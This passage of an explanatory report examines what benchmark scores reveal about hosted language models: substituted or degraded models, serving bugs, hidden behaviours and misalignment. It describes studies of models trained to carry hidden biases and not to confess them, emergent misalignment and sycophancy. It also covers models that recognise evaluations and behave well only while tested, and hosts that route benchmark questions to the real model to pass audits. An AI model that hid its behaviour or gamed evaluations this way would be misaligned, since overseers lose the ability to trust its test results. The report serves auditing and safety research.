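for one run of each model and for ten. If the tester accepts a 5% false alarm rate, one run of each catches the quantized copy about 46% of the time, and ten runs catch it more than 99% of the time.

Repetition helps this much because the questions stay the same, and a tester checking only whether two models are the same can count any difference that keeps coming back as evidence that they aren't. A tester comparing the models' general knowledge would also have to allow for luck in the choice of questions, which running the same ones again wouldn't reduce.

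The method needs many more runs if the host sends only some requests to the quantized copy. If it sends one in ten, the expected drop in score shrinks from 0.33 points to 0.033, and the tester would need about 450 runs of each model to detect it 95% of the time. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so that is more than six million answers from each model.

### Honest hosts with different scores

These calculations assume that an honest host's scores would differ from those of the tester's copy only through random variation. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, show that this assumption is often wrong. They ran five open-weight models on four benchmarks, using five popular serving programs and a standard reference program. They kept the weights, prompts, hardware and requested settings the same across programs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one small reasoning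 model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with the serving program Ollama.

Much of that gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words and so causes problems when the model has to copy numbers from one step of a calculation to the next. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra token at the start of the prompt. In a separate test, removing that token raised the score by 7.4 points.

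Other differences come from rounding inside the serving programs and are much harder to remove. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, the small model Qwen3 4B got 77 right with one program and 69 with another. Pape and colleagues had set the models to always choose the most probable token, so each program's total was the same in all twelve repeated runs. More runs would only make a tester more certain that the programs' scores differed, even though both programs were running the right model.

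Suppose legitimate differences in settings and software make hosts' average MMLU scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The tester doesn't know this and keeps the thresholds from the earlier calculation.

| | Quantized copies flagged | Honest hosts flagged | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No honest differences, one run each | 46% | 5% | 9.3 |
| No honest differences, ten runs each | over 99% | 5% | 20 |
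| Honest differences, one run each | 48% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Honest differences, ten runs each | 76% | 36% | 2.1 |

When honest hosts' scores differ from those of the tester's copy, repeating the test makes a positive result weaker evidence. About half of honest hosts score at least slightly below the tester's copy, so the share flagged approaches half as the number of runs grows. The tester could raise the threshold until only 5% of honest hosts failed, but the test would then catch 23% of the quantized copies with one run of each model and only 28% with ten.

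As in the ImageNet retest, rankings were more stable than absolute scores. In 19 of 20 combinations of serving program and benchmark, the models in Pape and colleagues' study ranked in the same order as with the reference program. Stable rankings don't help here, because the tester needs to know whether one model's score has changed.

A better approach is to remove legitimate differences between hosts before comparing their scores. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, tries to do this with a set of tests for outside hosts, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Users had reported strange benchmark scores, and many turned out to come from wrong settings. A host must now pass a check of its settings before it runs the benchmarks. These include the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, which requires long answers and so can reveal quantization damage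 and memory faults that short tests miss. MMLU's one-letter answers may therefore understate the harm from quantization. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is reasonable for approving a host but too long for hourly checks.

### The wrong model with the right score

A replacement can also score almost the same as the model it replaces. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They tested eight models on each of three of these services.

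Zhang and colleagues identified the models with LLMmap, which sends a set of probing questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked more like a different model's. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on GPQA Diamond, only 1.7 points below the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. Pape and colleagues found larger gaps on the same benchmark, of 3.5 to 8.6 points, between programs serving the same model. The two models were easier to tell apart on AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

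The opposite happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. LLMmap identified it correctly at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% there on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. Replacement and degradation are therefore separate conditions, and a test for one can miss the other. A benchmark is the more natural test for degradation because it measures how good the answers are.

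Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rates of their identity tests, using three honest and three dishonest setups of their own. LLMmap detected 95% of the replacements and falsely flagged honest setups 3% of the time. Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source, detected 81% and falsely flagged honest setups 5% of the time. These rates come from testing the same six setups many times, so they are weak evidence of how either test would perform on the variety of honest hosts on the market.

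### Testing the text itself

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for detecting a host that replaces only some of its answers. The tester sends ordinary prompts, collects one answer to each, and uses a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how likely that model was to write each answer. The test does not consider whether the answers are correct.

The calculation starts with surprisal, another name for the loss on a single token in the perplexity formula. A token with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9. That is unremarkable where the model was very unsure what would come next, but odd where it was almost certain. API-TAIL therefore compares each token's surprisal *s* with the average surprisal *H* that the model itself expected at that point, and adds up the differences over the whole answer:

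$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. If the claimed model wrote the answer, *z* should be near zero, usually between −2 and 2. Another model will sometimes produce tokens to which the claimed model assigns very low probability, which gives a large positive *z*.

Next, the test adjusts for the host's temperature setting, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. If the host uses a higher temperature than the tester expects, every answer will look more surprising. API-TAIL tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the *z* values closest to zero. This removes most of a shift that affects all the answers, but it can't make a few odd answers from another model look normal.

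Finally, the test counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that varied in temperature, penalties, precision and standing instructions. For each configuration, they found the count that honest batches exceeded only 5% of the time, then used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a host fails if more than 7 answers in 200 have a *z* still above 3.

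Leaving out some legitimate configurations can cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues removed the configurations with penalties, the test falsely flagged the service run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of trials, because that service applies such a penalty. But allowing for every legitimate configuration usually makes a test less sensitive. Model Equality Testing, calibrated on the same configurations, never caught a host that replaced 10% of its short answers. API-TAIL without the temperature adjustment missed all such hosts in three of four setups.

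The test did much better with the adjustment. Mei and colleagues tried API-TAIL on 26 honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then mixed in answers from other models, in 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers replaced, the test caught the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

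All three weaker results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. On short answers, the test detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on the host. On long answers, the test detected one host's version 69% of the time but almost never detected the version on the developer's platform. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced, it detected that version only 7% of the time. The two hosts were supposedly running the same substitute, so the way a host serves a model can affect the test's sensitivity as well as its specificity.

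These rates determine how much a tester can learn from a result. Suppose one host in twenty replaces 10% of its answers with the old Qwen model, in the version that was easier to catch on long answers. A host that fails has about a 33% chance of being dishonest if the tester asks for short answers and a 95% chance if the tester asks for long ones, even using the highest false alarm rate among the honest services. A host that passes still has a 3.5% chance of being dishonest with short answers and a 1.6% chance with long ones, compared with 5% before testing.

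The test's specificity also depends on which hosts count as honest. The 26 services didn't include hosts that used 4-bit weights, ignored the requested temperature or openly added their own standing instructions. One service that added such instructions failed the test in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% of trials with long ones, though it may well have been running the right model. All eight services that used 4-bit weights almost always passed on short answers. Mei and colleagues treat some quantization as legitimate, so a customer who pays for full precision needs a different test.

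API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Its advantage over public benchmarks is that it uses ordinary prompts, which are harder for a dishonest host to pick out. Cai and colleagues warn that such a host could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Developers can compare their own service with a copy of the model that they know works correctly, but they can still miss a fault for weeks. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs and says the company never lowers quality because of demand.

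The earliest bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Conversations tended to stay on the wrong server, so some users had a far worse experience than average. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

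On 25 August, a wrong setting began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in answers to English questions. A third bug affected how some servers searched for the most probable next tokens. The search missed the most probable one only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

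Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and small trial releases didn't reveal the problem. Anthropic says the benchmarks were noisy and Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so a bad token didn't necessarily produce a wrong answer. It also says that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and that the symptoms differed between platforms, which made the complaints look random.

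By a rough calculation, an average score was unlikely to reveal the routing bug at the start, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If the wrong server lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%, the average would fall by only 0.08 points, and detecting this reliably would take over five million answers before and after the change. At the 16% peak, about 14,000 would be enough, but only if the test requests were routed the same way as customers' requests. A benchmark run on a separate, correctly configured server would never have detected the bug.

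Anthropic's changes address both problems. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and decided to run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also replaced the faulty token search with an exact one and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. This check tests for the bug that produced them far more directly than a programming or mathematics benchmark does.

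### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Users complained again in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, all in the software around the model. Developers who accessed the model directly were unaffected. Even a perfect test for replacement would have missed the problem, because users were getting the right model.

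On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks at medium effort, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a feature meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model lost its record of why it had made earlier decisions. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug because it occurred only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session cannot detect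 such a bug, however many tasks it contains.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep the model's final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, the company removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A broad set of evaluations will produce some drops by chance, but this drop appeared in both models tested, so chance is a less likely explanation.

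Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a longer trial, more tests and a gradual release. More Anthropic staff will use the public version, which should help them find faults that no benchmark covers.

Both accounts come from the company whose service failed, and outsiders can't fully check them. Fortune (2026) expected the second account to add to speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. A score can't confirm this or rule it out, because a drop looks the same whether the company made a mistake or was saving money.

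Outsiders' own tests were not always better. In April 2026, the operators of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and that this proved the model had been weakened. BeInCrypto reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier test had used six tasks and the later one thirty. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. Users were right that Claude Code had got worse that spring, but this comparison provided very little evidence of it.

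## Can capability scores reveal hidden behaviour or misaligned goals?

A degraded model gives at least some worse answers, which a benchmark can detect. A hidden behaviour, meaning something a model does in certain situations without its users' knowledge, may not make its benchmark answers any worse. For example, a model might quietly favour one country's interests whenever it discusses foreign policy, but that preference should not make it worse at algebra. A misaligned goal, meaning one that the model's developers did not intend, may also leave its scores unchanged.

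### When every likelihood ratio is 1

A score *s* has its own likelihood ratio:

$$LR(s) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{behaviour present})}{P(s \mid \text{behaviour absent})}$$

If models with and without the behaviour have the same distribution of scores, this fraction is 1 for every *s*. Someone who gave a model a 5% chance of having a hidden behaviour before the test should still give it 5% afterwards, whether it scored 40% or 95%. At any threshold the test flags the same share of both groups, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.5. Adding items doesn't help, because a more precise score still has the same distribution in both groups.

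Adding other benchmarks helps only if the combination of scores differs between the groups, which can happen even when no single benchmark shows a difference. For example, ordinary models that are good at maths might also be good at following instructions, while models with the behaviour might tend to be good at only one of the two.

The argument is valid, but its premise is an empirical claim, which researchers can check by training models to misbehave and then testing them on ordinary benchmarks.

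### Do misbehaving models score lower?

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a large NVIDIA model to give risky medical, financial and sports advice. Such training often causes emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow bad habit also misbehaves on unrelated questions. To test a way of limiting this, they first trained some copies of the model on documents explaining that an AI may behave unsafely only in a special mode marked by an invented word. They then trained these copies on the bad advice with that word in the instructions. When the word was absent, these copies gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for copies that had not seen the documents. The rates for other kinds of misbehaviour were 17% and 41%.

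O'Brien and colleagues also ran eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025. On most of them, scores varied little across the versions, so one version could misbehave more than twice as often as another and still score about the same. However, all the versions had received the bad-advice training, so the comparison doesn't include a model without it.

In a further test, telling the better-behaved copies in their instructions that they were in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, raised their rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. Their weights did not change. A benchmark run with ordinary instructions would give a single score for a model with two very different rates of misbehaviour.

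Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give figures for many more models. They trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets of bad answers, such as insecure code, wrong legal advice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They then looked for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out any on the subject of the training. For each kind they calculated

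$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{rate after training} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves at every opportunity. Capability is the average score on three benchmarks, which cover school science, maths and instruction following.

| Model | Average behavioural shift | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
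| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Six of the eight models shifted by about 0.2 or more. Only two of those six lost more than two points of capability, and three gained slightly.

Across all combinations of model and dataset, larger capability drops tended to go with larger behavioural shifts, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.27 for hallucination, −0.16 for deception, −0.07 for sycophancy and −0.04 for discrimination. Even the strongest, for hallucination, accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Part of that correlation may come from how Domingues and colleagues measured hallucination, because a model that has lost factual knowledge will make mistakes that the judge may count as misbehaviour.

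On average, the models trained on bad answers lost 1.36 points and the controls gained 0.14, a difference of 1.5 points. Suppose that the scores of otherwise similar models have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a regulator tests for misbehaviour by flagging any model that scores below 95% of ordinary models. The test would catch about 9% of the misbehaving models. Its likelihood ratio would be 1.8, so if 5% of models misbehave, a flagged model has about a 9% chance of misbehaving.

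A tester who has the original model can detect a much smaller drop by running the same questions on both models, as with quantized copies. But a drop only shows that something changed the model. The cause could be quantization, faulty serving software, clumsy training on harmless material or deliberate underperformance.

Comparing capability scores across datasets is no more helpful for detecting misbehaviour. Training on wrong maths lowered scores on the maths benchmark by 22.6 points, which mainly shows that the models had learned to do maths badly. Training on sycophantic answers produced one of the larger average shifts in other misbehaviour, 0.33, while scores for maths and instruction following rose by nearly two points each.

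### Equality by design

These experiments may make the premise look stronger than it is. The misbehaving models were model organisms, and Wang and colleagues argue that a good model organism should keep the capabilities of the model it came from. If researchers discard organisms that score badly, the rest will have similar scores partly because they were selected that way.

A researcher could restore some of the capability a model lost in training, and leave its bias intact, by averaging it with the original model as Wang and colleagues did. As they increased the original's share in a medical model biased about patients' ages, its accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% of the original's level to 97%. The bias was as strong as before with 80% of the trained change left, and it fell below the level they required only at 60% or less.

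Preserving a model's capability is still more of a recommendation than a rule. Of the eleven earlier works that Wang and colleagues surveyed, only four reported scores on tests of knowledge. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and later tested three of them on four instruction-following benchmarks. The three kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on average. The researchers consider the side effects they found normal for narrow training on a fairly small model.

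The experiments show that a model can misbehave a great deal without losing capability, so a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But even apart from selection, they can't establish that the two score distributions are equal for models whose bad behaviour nobody planned. A goal that developed over months of ordinary training might come with higher scores, lower scores or no difference.

### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

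The opposite mistake is to treat a test as a measure of safety when it mostly measures capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The models it tested are now old, but it is still the standard demonstration of the problem.

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the single combination of twelve benchmarks that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' benchmark results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scaling each so that higher meant safer.

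| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Fairness in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
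| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the first three tests in the table are as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability benchmark is. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics correlate with capability, while tests of how it tends to act may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation each time.

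A more capable model may know more about ethics, so such a score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with capability. But the score isn't evidence of anything beyond that knowledge, such as an inclination to act on it.

Even a sound-looking formula can hide the problem. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, averages the squared difference between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. Take a model that is 50% confident on every two-option question and right half the time. Its confidence is perfectly justified, and its Brier score is 0.25. A second model is 95% confident and right only 85% of the time, so it is overconfident, but it gets

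$$0.85 \times 0.05^2 + 0.15 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.14$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and an overconfident model can score better than a well-calibrated one by answering more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between Brier scores and accuracy among chat models. The correlation was only 0.20 for a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy.

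Sycophancy is an exception to the equal-distributions premise. More capable models were more sycophantic in 2024, so capability scores helped predict sycophancy across that group. If both measures followed a bell curve, flagging every model of above-average capability would catch about 74% of the more sycophantic half and clear 74% of the rest. The likelihood ratio would be 2.8, close to the usual laboratory minimum. But this test would only identify the more capable models, so it couldn't show which of two equally capable models was more sycophantic.

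*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), examines the same issue question by question. It uses the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. From the models' successes and failures, the method estimates how strong each model is on a few underlying abilities and which of those abilities each question draws on. The analysis produced one dimension for safety and another for reasoning every time Ai2 ran it, although Ai2 had not labelled any benchmark as a test of either.

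Performance on tests of harmful requests is fairly separate from reasoning ability. WildJailbreak and HarmBench both had correlations of 0.90 with the safety dimension (ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary), but their correlations with the reasoning dimension were 0.14 and 0.32. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of 0.97 with reasoning and 0.21 with safety, so it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in safety between models. The maths benchmark MATH accounts for about 17%. Capability scores are therefore almost uninformative about whether a model refuses harmful requests.

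Scores on two well-known safety benchmarks turned out to track reasoning. One of them, BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and 0.06 with safety. Ren and colleagues had found a similar result for the BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer (0.77), but not for the ambiguous ones (−0.37). A model could test positive for prejudice on BBQ only because it misreads the questions.

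WMDP has the reverse problem. It tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and counts a failure to answer as the safe result, so models that reason better score lower (−0.89). A weak model that would comply with any request could look safe on WMDP because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Ai2's analysis covers models released by March 2025, and a different mix of benchmarks might have produced different dimensions. "Safety" here mostly means refusing harmful requests, which anyone can observe by sending such requests. A model could refuse all of them and still quietly favour one country in its policy advice, and finding that bias would require a test designed to detect it.

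### Searching for the behaviour itself

AuditBench is a set of 56 models for trying out such tests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from made-up documents describing it. Many then admitted to it when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods. The set covers every combination of behaviour, teaching method and method of discouraging confessions.

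In each audit, an AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) questioned a model and then got ten guesses at what the model was hiding. The audit succeeded if another AI judged that one of the guesses was right. The investigator always had an ordinary chat interface, and in most audits it also had one other tool. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to the chat interface | Success rate |
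|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second AI to write up to 100 varied prompts at once. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat.

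In one case, a purpose-built test found hidden favouritism through a comparison that no capability benchmark would have included. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. But when it had the model write the user's side of conversations, many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

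Success depended heavily on how the models were trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and in that group no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that developed a bad goal by itself.

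These success rates resemble sensitivities, but they have no matching specificity, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the investigator must always make ten guesses. An investigator that always guessed flattery and self-promotion would be right about eight of the 56 models without asking any questions. False alarms are a real possibility, because models under the honesty tool often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator then followed false leads. To measure specificity, Sheshadri and colleagues would have to include models with no hidden behaviour and let the investigator report that it had found nothing.

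For a given sensitivity, a negative audit result is most informative if the audit never flags a clean model. Suppose this is true and one model in ten has a hidden behaviour. If an audit with 58% sensitivity finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With the 22.2% sensitivity of the hardest group, it falls only to 8%. Both audits are still more informative than a capability score with a likelihood ratio of 1, which would leave the probability at 10%.

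Tests of misbehaviour can also be too narrow. Most work on emergent misalignment relies on a short list of questions from the study that discovered it. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code or wrong maths scored zero on the eight-question version. On their wider test, however, the models trained on insecure code shifted by 0.18 in discrimination, and those trained on wrong maths shifted by 0.31 in deception. They also tested control models, which provided evidence about false positives that AuditBench lacks. On the four behaviours they checked most closely for effects of lost capability, the average shift was 0.26 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.02 for the controls.

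Audits may mostly find what a model reveals, so a model that didn't state its reasons would be harder to catch. Wang and colleagues ran a similar investigator on 163 biased medical models. When it used ordinary questioning, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

A purpose-built test works only if the model behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed what its instructions allow. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

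That may be a real improvement. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on "metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and said readers should consider the results together with its findings on models' awareness of being evaluated.

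The damage to a negative result is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the probability that a model with the hidden behaviour recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. The test can then catch it only in the remaining cases, so the negative likelihood ratio becomes

$$LR^{-} = \frac{1 - (1-a) \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

For a test that would otherwise have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a 10% chance beforehand that the model has the behaviour:

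| Chance that the model recognises the test and behaves well | Negative likelihood ratio | Probability of the behaviour after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.61 | 6.4% |
| 90% | 1.01 | 10.1% |

In the last row, good and bad models pass about equally often, so passing what was an excellent test of behaviour is now as uninformative as passing an algebra exam. A positive result is uninformative too, because the test flags 9% of the bad models and 10% of the good ones.

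Repeating the test helps little, since a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and give less weight to runs that contain them. But the search gives only a lower bound on *a*, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

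## Can better-designed sets of tests diagnose more?

A total score discards most of the information in a model's answers. Two models that both score 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions may have failed entirely different ones, and the total doesn't show whether a model missed only the hard questions or easy ones too. The problem may lie less in the benchmarks than in adding up the answers. Educational testing has methods for extracting more information from the same answers, and researchers now apply them to thousands of AI models at once.

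### Weighing the items

Item response theory gives every item its own properties. As Ai2 explains, some questions are harder than others, and some are better at telling strong test-takers from weak ones. In a common form of the theory, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The larger *a* is, the more steeply that chance rises with ability around this point. Analysts estimate all these values together from a table of many models' right and wrong answers.

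Suppose a strong model has an ability of 1, a weak one has an ability of −1, and both attempt two items of difficulty 0. On an item with a discrimination of 2, the strong model succeeds 88% of the time and the weak one 12%. On an item with a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. The strong model is therefore 7.4 times as likely as the weak one to get the first item right, but only 1.6 times as likely to get the second right. A right answer on the first item is thus stronger evidence of high ability, although a percentage score counts both answers equally.

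The method can also distinguish a harder test from a weaker model. In the ImageNet retest, accuracy fell so far that no model reached the 75% threshold. Because the same models were run on both tests, an analyst using item response theory would have attributed most of the drop to harder images. A threshold set on ability would have flagged roughly the same models both times.

An item is most informative when the model has about an even chance of getting it right. A diagnostic test therefore needs many discriminating items whose difficulty is near its threshold, and a benchmark built to rank the best models may have few such items.

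Ability is still a single number, though, and only a reference standard can show what level corresponds to being able to break into a company network. Ai2's BenchMIRT estimates several abilities at once. It correctly predicted 79% of held-out results, compared with 70% for a simpler method, but those results were also on benchmark questions.

### From a pattern of answers to a skill

Cognitive diagnosis models list which skills an AI model has or lacks, instead of placing it on a continuous scale of ability. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) applies this approach to language models for finance, with a test covering 70 financial concepts. Experts fill in a table, called a Q-matrix, of the skills each item requires. Software then looks for the list of skills that best explains a model's right and wrong answers.

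*Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), a study of physics tests for students, describes DINA as the foundational model of this kind. The name stands for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a test-taker needs all the skills an item requires, and the noise comes from slips and lucky guesses:

$$P(\text{right}) = (1-s)^{\eta}\, g^{\,1-\eta}$$

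In this formula, η is 1 if the model has every required skill and 0 otherwise. The slip rate *s* is how often a model with all the required skills gets the item wrong, and the guess rate *g* is how often a model missing at least one gets it right.

Each item is then a small diagnostic test with sensitivity 1 − *s* and specificity 1 − *g*. Suppose ten items all require the same skill, and each has a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.25. The likelihood ratios for one answer are

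$$LR_{\text{right}} = \frac{0.9}{0.25} = 3.6 \qquad LR_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0.1}{0.75} \approx 0.13$$

One answer is weak evidence, but the ratios multiply if the items are independent given the skill, meaning that among models with the same skill, success on one item doesn't make success on another more likely. For a model that gets eight of the ten right,

$$3.6^8 \times 0.133^2 \approx 500$$

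With a base rate of 2%, the probability that this model has the skill is 91%. A single answer can change the result greatly, because replacing a right answer with a wrong one divides the ratio by 27. Seven right answers give a ratio of about 19, and six give 0.7, which is slight evidence against the skill.

Now suppose all ten items share a flaw. The right option is usually the longest, and one in ten of the models without the skill has learned to pick the longest option. Those models get 90% of the items right, the same as models with the skill. The other unskilled models choose tempting wrong options a little more often, so the average guess rate is still 0.25. Checking the items one at a time would give the same sensitivity and specificity as before.

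But eight right answers out of ten now have a likelihood ratio of only 10, because a tenth of the unskilled models get that result as often as the skilled ones do. The probability that the model has the skill drops from 91% to 17%. Even a thousand more items with the same flaw couldn't raise the ratio above 10. A leak of the whole answer file would have a similar effect. The problem may not be detectable from the answers alone, since a cluster of unskilled models with high scores looks like a cluster of skilled ones.

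### Skill profiles for thousands of models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the hardest problems in the maths benchmark MATH. They dropped models and problems with fewer than 5% correct answers, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems. They used software to group the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text, then used the models' answers to help correct the Q-matrix. For example, one problem is to find the smallest distance from the origin to a curve. Its text linked it to a skill involving the range of functions, and the models' answers linked it to equation solving as well.

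The guess rate averaged 0.15 and the slip rate roughly 0.5. With those rates, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, close to the one in the worked example, but a wrong answer has a ratio of about 0.6 instead of 0.13. Even models that supposedly have the skills for a problem fail it about half the time, so a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks them.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated models whose skills they knew. In a hard case, with 30 skills, 1,000 items, and slip and guess rates of 0.3, it classified about 98% of individual skills correctly but got the complete list right for only about 60% of the models. The simulated models followed DINA's rules, so this tests the calculation but not whether real models either fully have or fully lack each skill.

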